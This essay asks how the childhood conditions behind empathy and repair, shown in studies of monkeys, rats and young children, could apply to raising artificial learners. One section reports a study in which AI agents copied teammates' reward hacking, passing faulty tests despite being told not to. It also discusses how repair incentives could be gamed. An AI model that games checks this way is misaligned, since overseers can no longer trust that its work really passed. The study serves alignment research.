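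Bruce Alexander, a student of Harlow's, kept infant monkeys with their mothers but away from other young monkeys for four or eight months. When they later met others their age, they avoided contact and were unusually aggressive, especially those deprived for longer. They may have lacked practice at keeping quarrels from escalating. *Early-Life Social Isolation Influences Mouse Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, a study of encounters between male mice, cites similar research on fish, birds, rodents and primates. Animals from larger or more complex groups met strangers with threats or signs of submission, while those from impoverished surroundings typically just fought.

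Infant monkeys raised with peers but no mother form real attachments. *Peers as primary attachment sources in yearling rhesus monkeys* reports that eight such monkeys each preferred a particular companion to unfamiliar ones. But a frightened infant is poor at comforting another frightened infant. Nursery monkeys cling to each other, which keeps them from exploring, and Brunelli and colleagues explain that the clinging lasts so long because neither monkey breaks the other's grip.

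The clinging may come from always having the same companion. Zhang cites a study in which infants that lived with a changing series of partners behaved much like infants raised with their mothers in a complex social environment. A variety of peers might therefore replace some of what a mother provides.

For *Long-Term Effects of Infant Rearing Condition on the Acquisition of Dominance Rank* (2003), Bastian, Sponberg and colleagues compared monkeys from three backgrounds after they had lived together in mixed groups:

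| Company in the first six months | Rank at age three | Rank as adult females |
|---|---|---|
| mother and a social group | higher | highest |
| three or four peers, all day | higher | middle |
| a dummy, and peers for two or three hours a day | lower | lowest |

The amount of time with peers clearly affected rank at age three, when monkeys with constant peers ranked as high as those raised by their mothers. The adult results are less certain, because only six of the females had grown up with constant peers, and the gap between them and the bottom group could be due to chance. Rank is also a poor measure of whether a monkey gets on well with others, let alone whether it is kind.

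*Persistent Effects of Peer Rearing on Abnormal and Species-Appropriate Activities* (2016) is more encouraging. It compared 32 peer-reared and 40 mother-reared monkeys and found no difference in friendly or aggressive behavior, though the peer-reared animals had more abnormal habits, which persisted into adulthood. But each monkey lived only with others reared the same way, so peer-reared monkeys with the same unusual social behavior might have got along well with each other. Bastian and colleagues review earlier research in which peer-reared monkeys were more likely than mother-reared ones to be removed from their groups for excessive aggression.

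Peers seem to be especially useful for learning to handle conflict, and mothers for learning to be calm, but the two roles overlap, since monkeys that lack either can become too aggressive. The comparison is also uneven because the mother-reared infants in these experiments usually have other adults and a few playmates as well. Peer rearing therefore removes all the adults, not only the mother.

### Later effects on the brain and memory

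Massera, Bonaiuto and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal effects of early psychosocial deprivation on macaque executive function*, hid food in one of two wells while monkeys watched, then made them wait before choosing. They modeled the pull of the correct well as

> strength of memory = *w* × *e*^(−λ × delay)

where *w* is the strength before any delay and λ is how fast the memory fades. The ten peer-reared monkeys had a higher λ than the eleven mother-reared ones, both in adolescence and in early adulthood. As adults they were also more inclined to repeat their previous choice. So a childhood without adults may affect more than social behavior, although the samples were small.

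Peer-reared monkeys also spend more time on repetitive movements such as pacing. *Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found more of these movements in monkeys with a weaker link between activity in part of the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and activity in a region of the frontal lobe. However, keepers had separated most of the 14 peer-reared monkeys from their mothers because the mothers were inexperienced and might injure them, had no milk, or refused to take them back. The infants may have inherited a problem from these mothers or been less healthy to begin with.

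*Early Rearing Conditions Affect Monoamine Metabolite Levels* describes 434 infant monkeys that researchers randomly assigned to grow up with mothers or peers, and reports that rearing affected the breakdown products of brain chemicals such as serotonin. Because the assignment was random, the result shows that growing up without adults changes a monkey's brain chemistry. An artificial learner might have nothing like serotonin, but it could still learn to be fearful if its only companions were as helpless as it was.

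### Rats that cannot play

Peers might matter because they are equals or because they play. Sergio and Vivien Pellis, play researchers at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, have studied this question in rats. Young rats play-fight by trying to nuzzle the back of each other's neck, whereas rats in serious fights mostly bite the rump. A playing rat often attacks in a way that leaves it open to a counterattack, so the two keep switching between attacking and defending. A stronger animal can make itself a suitable partner for a weaker one by holding back.

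In 1978 Dorothy Einon and colleagues found that an hour of play a day protected rats from many of the effects of living alone, but an hour with a companion too drugged to play did not. Heather Bell, Sergio Pellis and Bryan Kolb (2010) housed young rats with other young rats or with adults, which seldom play. Play affected the development of neurons in one part of the frontal cortex, while the number of companions, playful or not, affected another part.

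Rats deprived of play also handle conflict badly. Caroline van den Berg and colleagues (1999) kept rats alone in their fourth and fifth weeks, when rats play most, and then housed them with other rats again. As adults, these rats were slower to submit when a male attacked them in his own territory, which made things worse for them. Isolation deprived them of more than play, but Einon's experiment with drugged companions makes the lack of play the most likely explanation.

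If play is what matters, another kind of partner could replace a peer. An adult who enjoyed wrestling and let the youngster win half the time might do just as well. A more capable partner could hold back in the same way for an artificial learner, provided the partner also had something to lose.

### Six children from Terezin

In 1945, six Jewish orphans, all about three years old, arrived at Bulldogs Bank, a house in Sussex. They had lived since infancy in the ward for motherless children at Theresienstadt, the Nazi camp at Terezin. According to 45 Aid's *Bulldogs Bank*, a history of the house, they had no toys there and their only outdoor space was a bare yard. Overworked adults had kept them alive, but the children had largely brought each other up.

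The psychoanalyst Anna Freud and Sophie Dann, who helped run the house, published an account of their year there in 1951. The TCJ's *‘An Experiment in Group Upbringing’ by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann* remarks that the children confounded all expectations. They broke toys and bit and hit the staff, but they were extraordinarily considerate of each other. They could not bear to be apart, had almost no rivalry, and made sure everyone got a share. When one boy cried because there was no cake left, two girls gave him the rest of theirs and petted him while he ate it.

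These children challenge the view that a child needs a devoted parent to develop concern for others, but they can't establish much more than that. Because all six grew up together, they are closer to one case than six. They had spent some of their first months with their mothers or with other adults whose care nobody recorded, and there was no comparison group. Their hostility to adults could have come from a lack of parents or from life in a concentration camp. Their closeness to one another could also have come from shared danger, in which case safer children left to themselves might be less generous. They also became attached to adults quite quickly, since they were upset when a helper left after a few weeks.

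The children's behavior fits Harris's description of groups. They were kind to members of their own small group and treated everyone else as an enemy, a combination the designer of an AGI would want to avoid.

### What equal capability means for an AI

Children of the same age are roughly equal in strength, speed, memory and knowledge, so it rarely matters which of these makes them peers. But an artificial learner could match its companions in one and differ greatly from them in another.

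Speed matters because the learner can do whatever it likes before a slow partner responds. Memory also matters, since a partner can punish cheating only for as long as it remembers it. Suppose cheating gains the learner 3 points, and the partner then withholds help worth 1 point a round until it forgets. If it forgets after two rounds, the learner comes out 1 point ahead each time it cheats. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions would therefore make a very poor peer for one that remembered them all, even if the two were equally intelligent.

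The relevant capability in these cases is how much each partner can help or harm the other, which is closer to *q* in the formula than to a test score. A designer could therefore make unequal partners peers by giving the slower one control over something the faster one needs, or a right to end the game. But the advantage has to be real, because on Byrnes's account a learner might barely react to the anger of a companion that could never affect it.

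Equal ability doesn't guarantee equal power. In a thesis on macaques, Chamove grouped juveniles by their former rank and concluded that many behaviors of high-ranking monkeys come from their position rather than the individual. A group of identical learners could likewise split into dominant and subordinate members, and each would then practice only one role. Designers could prevent this by regularly changing who controls what.

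Copies of one model seem like ideal peers. They start with the same abilities, run at the same speed, and can improve at the same rate, whereas a fast learner would soon outgrow any other companion. They can also have conflicting interests to negotiate, for example when two copies with separate tasks must share one supply of computing time.

If a learner's peers are copies of itself, it can predict what they want by asking what it would want, and will usually be right, so it never has to learn that others see things differently. Like the card-matching agents that failed with strangers, it could be considerate toward its copies but not know how to treat a human being. Copies also share blind spots, so if one mistakes an unfair arrangement for a fair one, the others probably will too.

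Copies of an agent can match it in power, but they provide little of the disagreement that Piaget thought made equals useful. Giving the copies different memories and goals would help. Mixing in models with different training would also help, as long as the differences didn't let one model dominate.

### Cheating that spreads between copies

Peers can also teach each other to misbehave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in teams of AI agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly.

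In 14 of the 17 experiments, every agent was the same OpenAI model, so teammates were copies. Agents could read a file of their teammates' work that labeled each submission as accepted or rejected:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| no teammates | 7% |
| only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| a teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| a teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

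The reviewer had rejected all but one of the cheats. In networks of 256 agents, one planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing had a label. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

It is less clear that the influence depended on the cheat coming from a peer. When Vaid told single agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such message. Agents also copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt in 72 of 84 cases, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from learning that cheating works and that the system allows it, and a teammate's cheat shows an agent both at once.

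The models' weights never changed, so the experiments also measured influence rather than development. Seventy percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. A learner that trained on its companions' accepted work might keep the habit, but Vaid did not test this.

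Honest peers also influenced agents' behavior. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. However, 82 percent of agents still cheated if the system had accepted the cheat before they read the warning. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

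## Opportunities for harm and repair

Vaid's agents broke a rule when they cheated, but they hurt nobody, so they had nobody to make it up to. Children often do hurt somebody. A three-year-old boy knocks over his sister's tower and she cries. He feels bad and helps her rebuild it, and she lets him go on playing. The episode has five steps, and the learner and its surroundings contribute differently to each:

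| Step | From the environment | From the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The learner causes harm | someone it can hurt | the ability to act |
| 2. It notices that it did | distress it can perceive and trace to its act | some grasp of cause and effect, and of what distress looks like |
| 3. It finds this unpleasant | – | a drive such as Sympathy Reward |
| 4. It tries to put things right | the means and the time | some idea of what would help |
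| 5. It sees that this worked | a victim who recovers and will make up | attention to the victim afterwards |

If the boy has no drive that makes his sister's crying unpleasant, he learns from the other steps only that pushing a tower makes it fall and his sister cry. If he has the drive but no way to repair the damage, he may learn to look away instead.

### Repair without a victim

Edward Tronick, who introduced the still-face procedure, uses "repair" to mean a return to matching emotional states after a mismatch. When he and his colleagues filmed mothers playing with their babies, the two were in matching states only about 30 percent of the time. A baby might turn away to rest just as its mother leaned in. She would lean back, and a few seconds later they would be smiling at each other again. In 1988 Tronick and Andrew Gianino reported that babies who experienced more repairs in ordinary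 play tried harder to re-engage their mothers during the still-face procedure.

Nobody in these scenes wrongs anyone, so the baby has no harm to notice or regret. Tronick's kind of repair requires a responsive partner who sometimes makes mistakes, which is a reason not to give an artificial learner a partner that always responds perfectly.

Early experience of repair might prepare a learner for moral repair, because someone who expects relationships to recover has more reason to approach a person they have hurt. Weaver and de Waal (2003) raise a similar possibility for other primates, that the attachment that calms an infant also affects how it learns to reconcile. The evidence from babies is only a correlation, though, and livelier babies may both get more repairs and try harder.

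### Toddlers who hit without provocation

Toddlers create many of their own opportunities to do harm. For *Infants' Unprovoked Acts of Force Toward Others*, Dahl (2015) asked 74 mothers about a recent occasion when their child, aged between 11 and 24 months, had hurt someone. He also filmed 26 other children at home at 14, 19 and 24 months. Jarrett (2015) reports in *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked* that 76 percent of the incidents the mothers described were unprovoked, as were 49 percent of those on film. The other filmed incidents were provoked (43 percent) or accidental (8 percent). Mothers may have been more likely to remember unprovoked attacks, which would explain the higher figure.

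In the unprovoked cases the child was rarely upset. Some children seemed to hit people for attention or to find out what would happen, and others hit the dog when they probably meant to stroke it. Cheerful toddlers used unprovoked force more than others. Provoked force increased throughout the second year, whereas unprovoked force peaked at around 18 months and then declined.

In *Theoretical Implications of a Joint Look at Early Prosocial and Aggressive Tendencies*, Dahl and Martinez argue that concern for other people's welfare guides neither hitting nor helping at first. Both become more common over the first two years of life, and both may be ways to start an interaction.

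Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others*, points out that toddlers depend on other people's reactions to learn that hitting is wrong, because hitting someone doesn't hurt the child who does it, as falling off a couch does. Parents also can't prevent hitting in advance the way they can prevent a fall with a stair gate. In the 26 families studied, mothers were firmer about hitting than about danger or mess. They more often held the child back or gave a direct order, and less often offered a distraction or a compromise. Children obeyed most and protested least when mothers intervened over hitting, although they may have been responding to their mother's tone and not to the victim.

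The decline after 18 months could be because children learn from the reactions they cause, or because sympathy simply matures at that age. Nobody has compared these toddlers with others who never had the chance to hit anyone.

Toddlers do each other only modest harm. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites combined observations of 323 toddlers, of whom only half hit or pushed another child, at an average of 1.6 acts per hour. Toddlers are also too weak to do much damage while they are learning. An artificial learner might be able to do much more, unless its designers restrict what it can do until it reliably minds hurting others.

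### Guilt in young children

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska studied guilt by handing children an adult's supposedly treasured object, which she had designed to fall apart. When it broke, observers looked for averted eyes, tension and distress. In 2002 she and her colleagues reported on about 100 children they had followed from the age of 22 months. Fearful children showed more guilt, and children whose mothers relied on forceful discipline showed less. Children who showed more guilt tended to break fewer rules later.

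In a 1997 paper, Kochanska found that a strong conscience was associated with gentle discipline in fearful children and with a warm, secure relationship with their mother in bold ones. If these associations are causal, designers who adjust an agent's fearfulness may also have to change how they respond when it does harm.

But a child who looks tense over a broken doll may just be afraid of getting into trouble. In *The prosocial functions of early social emotions*, Vaish (2018) adds that even attempts at repair are ambiguous. She follows the psychologist Martin Hoffman in treating guilt as a combination of sympathy for a victim and awareness of having caused the harm. A child who mends the doll might feel only sympathy for its owner, or might just want the doll fixed.

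*The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior* (Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2016) reports an experiment with 126 two- and three-year-olds. As The Atlantic describes it, an experimenter asked the children not to damage her tower and turned her back, and a marble then knocked part of it over. The researchers varied whether the child or an adult seemed responsible and whether the accident harmed anyone. Three-year-olds did the most to repair the damage when they had caused it and it had harmed someone. Two-year-olds did more whenever someone was harmed, no matter who was responsible.

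Vaish reports in *Social Emotions and their Prosocial Functions in Early Childhood* that where the two-year-olds looked depended on who had caused the accident. They had completed the second step, noticing who was responsible, but it did not yet affect what they did.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, looked for the feeling behind the behavior. A toy train carrying water crashed and spilled it over a man's side of the game, after either the child or an adult had started the train. Then either the child handed him a paper towel, or another adult snatched up the towel just as the child reached for it. The researchers measured how much the children's pupils had widened by the end, which is a sign of arousal:

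| Who started the train | Who gave the towel | Three-year-olds | Two-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| child | child | 1% | 2% |
| child | adult | 7% | 7% |
| adult | child | 2% | 3% |
| adult | adult | 3% | 3% |

Sympathy alone can't explain why children who had caused the spill stayed aroused when someone else helped, because the victim got his towel every time. Annoyance at losing the towel can't explain it either, because children who hadn't caused the spill lost it too. Hepach and colleagues think the children wanted to restore their relationship with the victim. But he had told them that they hit the button too hard, so they may have wanted to clear their names. In Byrnes's terms, Approval Reward would then explain the remaining arousal, and an agent with only Sympathy Reward might be content to let others repair the harm it caused.

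Only some toddlers try to make amends. In *Helping the One You Hurt*, Drummond, Hammond and colleagues (2016) led 32 toddlers to believe they had broken an adult's toy. Some confessed and tried to fix it, while others avoided the adult, which looked more like shame. Those who confessed were later quicker to help an adult in distress.

The last step of repair depends on the victim, who must accept the amends. In an experiment that Vaish describes, two adults accidentally tore a child's drawing and only one showed remorse. Five-year-olds were more forgiving of the remorseful adult, but four-year-olds were more forgiving only if that adult explicitly apologized. Very young peers may therefore be poor at accepting amends, and a learner might need older partners for its first attempts at repair.

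The experiments show that guilt affects children's behavior by about age three. All these children had grown up with ordinary opportunities for harm and repair, so the experiments can't show whether guilt would have developed without those opportunities.

### Explaining the victim's suffering

Hoffman thought parents play an important part in the second step. When a child hurts someone, a parent can threaten, withdraw affection, or point out what the child has done to the victim ("You pushed him, and now he's crying because his knee hurts"). Hoffman called the last of these induction. It directs the child's attention to the victim's distress, which arouses sympathy, and identifies the child as the cause, which turns the sympathy into guilt. After many such episodes, the child begins to feel guilty at the thought of a harmful act without the parent saying anything.

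In Hoffman's account, the parent has to apply just enough pressure to make the child listen. If there is too little pressure, the child ignores the explanation, but if there is too much, the child thinks about the angry parent and forgets the victim.

In 1979 Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues trained mothers of toddlers to record incidents in which someone was distressed. Toddlers whose mothers explained the harm with strong feeling were more likely to make amends, whereas calm, neutral explanations seemed to have little effect. The study included only 16 mothers, who reported on their own children, and a sympathetic child may prompt more explanations. Still, the difference suggests that information about the harm was not enough to get toddlers to make amends.

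An artificial learner may need explanations more than a toddler does, because much of the harm it could do would be out of sight or slow to appear. For example, if it deletes a file that somebody needs next month, nobody will be upset at the time.

### Monkeys with conciliatory companions

The best experimental evidence comes from monkeys. De Waal and Johanowicz (1993), in *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*, define reconciliation as a friendly reunion between opponents shortly after a fight. Reconciliation is rare among rhesus monkeys and common among stumptail macaques. De Waal and Ren (1988), in *Comparison of the reconciliation behavior of stumptail and rhesus macaques*, describe a typical stumptail reunion, in which one monkey presents its rear and the other clasps its haunches. Stumptails reconcile this way with companions whether or not they are close.

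De Waal and Johanowicz housed young rhesus monkeys with young stumptail macaques for five months, then removed the stumptails and observed the rhesus monkeys with their own species. Control monkeys of the same age and sex went through the same procedure without stumptails. The share of fights that ended in reconciliation tripled among the monkeys that had lived with stumptails. The change was gradual and persisted after the stumptails were removed.

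Rhesus monkeys that live together already fight, so they have opportunities to make up, but they reconciled little until they lived with stumptails. A stumptail that readily accepts an approach after a fight provides the fifth step, and a rhesus monkey whose approaches succeed has a reason to make more of them. The stumptails also set an example, and their relaxed attitude to rank may have made fights less frightening. De Waal and Johanowicz favor a change in general social attitude as the explanation, but their design can't separate it from the others.

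Grooming and aggression both decreased over time, so the monkeys had not simply become friendlier in every way. The share of fights that were reconciled tripled, but the number of reconciliations did not, because there were fewer fights. If 20 fights with 10 percent reconciled became 10 fights with 30 percent reconciled, reconciliations would rise only from two to three.

The persistence is an encouraging sign that the effects of a childhood can last. But if the monkeys' later companions had also lived with stumptails, each monkey was still among partners who welcomed an approach. A harder test would have put a single monkey that had lived with stumptails into an ordinary rhesus group.

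In another experiment, in 1993, Marina Cords and Sylvie Thurnheer made pairs of long-tailed macaques need each other more by training them to work together for food, and the pairs then reconciled about three times as often as before. This would be easy to copy with artificial agents, but it might produce an agent that makes amends only to those useful to it. The stumptails' habit of making up with everyone is closer to what a designer would want.

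### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that people have an innate mechanism that makes them stop what they are doing and feel uncomfortable when somebody shows distress, such as by looking sad or crying. He took the idea from reports that some animals break off an attack when their opponent signals submission. In his account, a child who hits others sees their distress again and again, until just the thought of hitting triggers the mechanism. Byrnes's Thought Assessors could learn this association in the same way.

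A learner without the mechanism should keep attacking when its victim cries, feel no unease when it imagines violence, and see little difference between hitting and talking in class. Blair tested the last prediction on ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths made little distinction between harmful acts and breaches of convention, and rarely mentioned the victim's welfare. But they rated both as seriously wrong, possibly to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of the test in which exaggerating didn't help, and overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners told the two kinds of act apart.

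The prediction about feelings has held up better. In 1997 Blair and his colleagues found that psychopaths had a weaker skin response than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress, but a normal response to threatening pictures. So it seems possible to know which acts harm people without being much moved by the harm. More opportunities to hurt others would give such a learner more practice at it.

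Blair's mechanism explains why a child stops hitting, but not why the child then fetches a bandage. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward can explain both, but his theory also holds that an enemy's suffering is pleasant, so a learner whose first victims are rivals might learn to enjoy causing harm. The learner's early victims should therefore be individuals it already likes.

### Asking instead of testing limits

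Yudkowsky thinks it would be stupid and dangerous to build an AI that tests its limits by misbehaving, as children do, when it could just ask what they are. Asking is clearly a better way to learn rules because it is quick, hurts nobody, and works for acts that nobody could safely try even once. Language models' training data also contains far more information about what hurts people than any toddler could learn by hitting others.

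Asking has two weaknesses. The learner has to suspect that an act might be harmful, and a toddler who strokes the dog too hard doesn't suspect this. The learner can also be told that an act is harmful without coming to care. Vaid's agents were instructed not to cheat, but most of those that saw a cheat get accepted cheated anyway. *Children's Sympathy, Guilt, and Moral Reasoning in Helping, Cooperation, and Sharing*, a six-year study, found that the link between children's moral reasoning and their helpfulness depended on how sympathetic they were.

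But this gap doesn't justify letting an AI hurt people. Hurting people won't give a learner the drive if it lacks it, and a learner that has the drive could learn to connect an act with a victim's pain by seeing somebody else commit the act. Once it has made enough of these connections, a verbal answer may affect it too. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against making a learner discover rules through misbehavior, but weaker against letting it make amends for the accidents it will have anyway.

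### Observed and simulated harm

A film can show an act, the victim's distress and a successful apology. In the train experiment, children who only watched the accident still helped, but they lacked the wish to be the one who helped. A learner raised on films might similarly care about victims but feel no special responsibility for the ones it harms itself.

In a simulation, the learner can cause the harm itself. Experiments on toddlers suggest this could work, because the researchers staged every accident and the victims were acting, yet the children felt guilty because they believed the harm was real. An advanced AI would be harder to fool, and if it could tell simulated victims from real ones, it might learn that hurting the simulated ones doesn't matter. Worse, it might later mistake a real victim for a simulated one.

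Programmers often train artificial agents in episodes and reset the world after each one. If an agent harms another shortly before a reset, it never has to face the consequences and never gets a chance to repair the harm. The victim therefore has to stay in the environment after the harm and remember it.

Repair can also become too rewarding. Suppose the victim thanks the learner warmly for its help:

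> gain from harming and then repairing = reward from thanks − discomfort at the harm − effort of repair

If the learner gains 3 from being thanked and loses 1 to discomfort and 1 to effort, it gains a net 1 each time it breaks something and fixes it. Something similar happened in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving toward a goal without penalizing it for moving away, and it rode in circles. To prevent the learner from gaining by doing harm and repairing it, designers would have to keep the reward for making amends below the combined loss from discomfort and effort.

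Small, real harms may be better than simulated ones. A learner could spoil a partner's drawing, use up computing time that the partner needed, or lose a file that the designers have secretly backed up. The partner would really be worse off for a while, and the learner could help. If the partner is an artificial agent that can suffer, the designers also have to consider whether it is ethical to expose it to these harms.

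## Physical and simulated bodies

The boy who knocked over his sister's tower had a body, and so did she. Turing was willing to give up his machine's legs and eyes, Viteri thinks a body is irrelevant, and many roboticists insist on one. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "embodiment" can mean at least four things:

| Sense of embodiment | In a child | In a simulation |
|---|---|---|
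| moving and sensing in a space | she walks over to a friend and sees the room from where she stands | a position, a viewpoint, and actions that change both |
| having needs that can go unmet | she gets hungry, tired and hurt | internal variables that drift unless the learner acts |
| being touched and warmed | her father holds her when she is frightened | a contact signal, and some effect of that signal on the learner |
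| sharing a body plan with others | her friend's hands look and move like hers | companions with the same simulated body |

Video games already provide the first. The second takes little code, and a learner's reward depends on the variable whether or not it measures a real stomach. The fourth is easy to arrange among artificial agents, but a simulated body won't make a learner resemble the people it meets later. Touch is the hardest to judge because it serves several functions in young mammals that are not obvious from watching them.

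### Cloth mothers and wire mothers

Psychologists in the 1950s mostly believed that babies come to love their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, tested this on eight newborn monkeys. Each had access to two dummy mothers, one of bare wire mesh and one covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. Harlow heated both, so they differed in feel but not in warmth. Four infants got their milk from the cloth dummy and four from the wire one.

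Both groups spent far more time on the cloth dummy. The infants that fed from the wire dummy responded to it less as they grew older, the opposite of what should happen if feeding creates the attachment. When a moving toy bear frightened them, they went to the cloth dummy regardless of which dummy had fed them. In a strange room, the cloth dummy's presence halved their signs of distress. Harlow later covered it with a clear plastic box, and the sight of it still calmed them almost as well, so an attachment formed through touch could evidently work without touch afterwards.

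Four other infants had no dummy until they were 250 days old. At first they screamed and kept as far away as possible, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth one. Infants that had known it from birth spent roughly twice as long on it, though Harlow measured the two groups at different ages.

Harlow thought infant monkeys bonded as strongly with a cloth dummy as with a real mother, but his comparison included only two infants with real mothers. Even if he was right about attachment, monkeys raised with a dummy and a few hours a day with peers later fell to the lowest ranks of their groups. A soft surface can therefore meet one outcome criterion, attachment, without meeting another, social standing.

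### Hidden regulators

A rat pup that loses its mother first cries and searches. Over the following hours its heart slows, its temperature drops, it sleeps badly and it produces less growth hormone. In *Relationships as Regulators*, Hofer (1984) describes how his laboratory came to doubt that these were all one reaction to loss. A familiar littermate, or even an anesthetized mother, stopped the crying but not the slower changes.

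Hofer first supposed that pups noticed something was wrong with the unresponsive mother and became upset. Instead, his team found that restoring a single feature of the mother could completely prevent one of the slow changes and leave the others as they were. He called these features regulators hidden within the relationship:

| From the mother | Effect on a two-week-old pup |
|---|---|
| body warmth | raises activity |
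| touch and smell | lower activity |
| milk in the gut | keeps the heart rate up |
| sugar in the milk | keeps oxygen use up |
| strokes along the back | keep growth hormone up |
| regular timing of milk and touch | more dreaming sleep, fewer awakenings |

The changes look like a single syndrome because losing the mother removes all the regulators at once. Someone who removes a component from an artificial learner's surroundings and sees several problems appear together could likewise mistake them for a single problem, though they might have separate causes and need separate remedies.

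None of the outcomes in the table is social, and most involve organs that an artificial learner doesn't have. Simulating a mother's warmth and milk to regulate those missing organs would be wasted effort. But warmth could matter indirectly. In *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates*, IJzerman, Coan and colleagues (2015) suggest that attachment builds on the infant's need to save energy by sharing somebody's body heat, though they describe many of the links as informed conjecture. If they are right, the agent must have a need that other individuals can meet, and heat is only one example.

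Some of a mother's effects also depend on who she is. Graf, Zanca and colleagues (2022) note in *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma* that an unfamiliar neutral smell could not replace the mother's own, and that a parent soothes a crying child better than a stranger who does the same things. An infant learns who its caregiver is, and that person's touch then has more effect. Infants can also become attached to caregivers who hurt them. Puppies sought out a person who gave them shocks, and infant monkeys stayed attached to a wire dummy that hurt them. A designer who copied this mechanism exactly would get a learner that could become attached to whoever handled it first, even if that person treated it badly.

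### Brush strokes in place of licking

Stroking isolated rat pups with a camera-lens brush replaced one of these regulators and made the pups grow. In *Intergenerational effects of complete maternal deprivation and replacement stimulation on maternal behavior*, Gonzalez, Lovic and colleagues (2001) asked whether stroking could also replace a mother's influence on how a rat later treats its own young.

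They raised female rat pups without mothers from the fourth to the twentieth day of life. To imitate licking, they stroked some pups minimally and others much more often. When these rats had litters, they retrieved, licked and crouched over their pups less than mother-raised rats did, and spent more time digging and chasing their tails. The minimally stroked rats accounted for most of the difference. The rats stroked more often fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the stroking seems to have helped, but how much is unclear from these results.

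The motherless rats mothered their daughters poorly, and the daughters then mothered their own pups in the same way. If one generation of artificial agents brings up the next, a gap in the first upbringing could similarly persist after designers fix its original cause.

Strokes did less to improve how rats behaved toward other adults and juveniles. In *Complete maternal deprivation affects social, but not spatial, learning in adult rats*, motherless rats that had received strokes learned spatial tasks normally but did worse on three social tasks. For example, they treated a familiar young rat the same as a new one. In *Maternal and littermate deprivation disrupts maternal behavior and social‐learning of food preference*, Melo, Lovic and colleagues studied strokes, nest odor and the company of littermates, and report that these prevent the damage to maternal behavior and to learning from other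 rats what to eat.

A brush can replace a mother completely for growth but only partly for later maternal behavior, and it isn't enough for recognizing a companion. So it makes no sense to call something a functional substitute for a mother without naming the outcome. A designer who has shown that video can replace company for learning facts about people would still have to test whether it can do so for developing sympathy.

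A substitute for a mother's touch can also come too late. Yoshida, Harauma and colleagues (2026), in *Early-life maternal care is required for the typical development of calming responses*, brushed the backs of mouse pups about two weeks old. Pups that had lived with their mothers relaxed and became drowsy, and brushing them while they were isolated for half an hour kept their stress hormone at its normal level. Brushing had none of these effects on hand-fed pups that people had avoided stroking. The groups contained only three to six pups, but the difference was large. In mice, early care helps create the calming response to later touch. Programmers could build a calming response into an artificial learner, but if they wanted it to develop as it does in mice, they would have to supply early touch too.

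### People who cannot feel pain

In Byrnes's account, a learner reads other people's feelings with predictors trained on its own feelings. A few people are born unable to feel pain, so the account can be tested for that one feeling. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared such people with people who can feel pain.

People who had never felt pain and a comparison group gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words, and were about equally likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, the people who had never felt pain rated the injuries as less painful on average, varied more in their ratings, and found the clips less upsetting. Within this group, those with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings. The comparison group showed no such link, perhaps because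 people who know what an injury feels like don't need unusual empathy to react to seeing one.

Feeling pain is therefore not necessary for recognizing or responding to it in others, but it helps when the victim shows no sign of pain. An artificial learner without pain might respond well to a crying child but overlook a quiet one with a broken wrist. The people in the study had been tired, frightened and sad, and had grown up among people who talked about pain, so their empathy is weak evidence about a learner with no unpleasant states at all. On Byrnes's theory, such a learner would have nothing to train its predictors on.

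*Walking a fine line* summarizes a later brain-scan study by Danziger, which found that watching someone in pain activated two regions involved in emotion whether or not the viewer had ever felt pain. But people who had never felt pain also used additional frontal regions. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that they reach the same response by a more deliberate route. That paper also found that dulling people's own pain through hypnosis weakened their brains' response to other people's pain. A preregistered study of 45 people, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, used a fake numbing gel on one hand and found no loss of empathy for other people's injuries to the same hand. Both experiments altered adults' pain only briefly, so they can't settle what a developing learner needs.

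More pain doesn't necessarily produce more sympathy. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with spinal cord injuries scored lower on concern for others than healthy people did, and links chronic pain to less helpful reactions. The injury also cuts off sensation from part of the body, which could contribute to these results. Still, a learner in constant distress might rarely attend to anyone else.

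### Movement and a shared body plan

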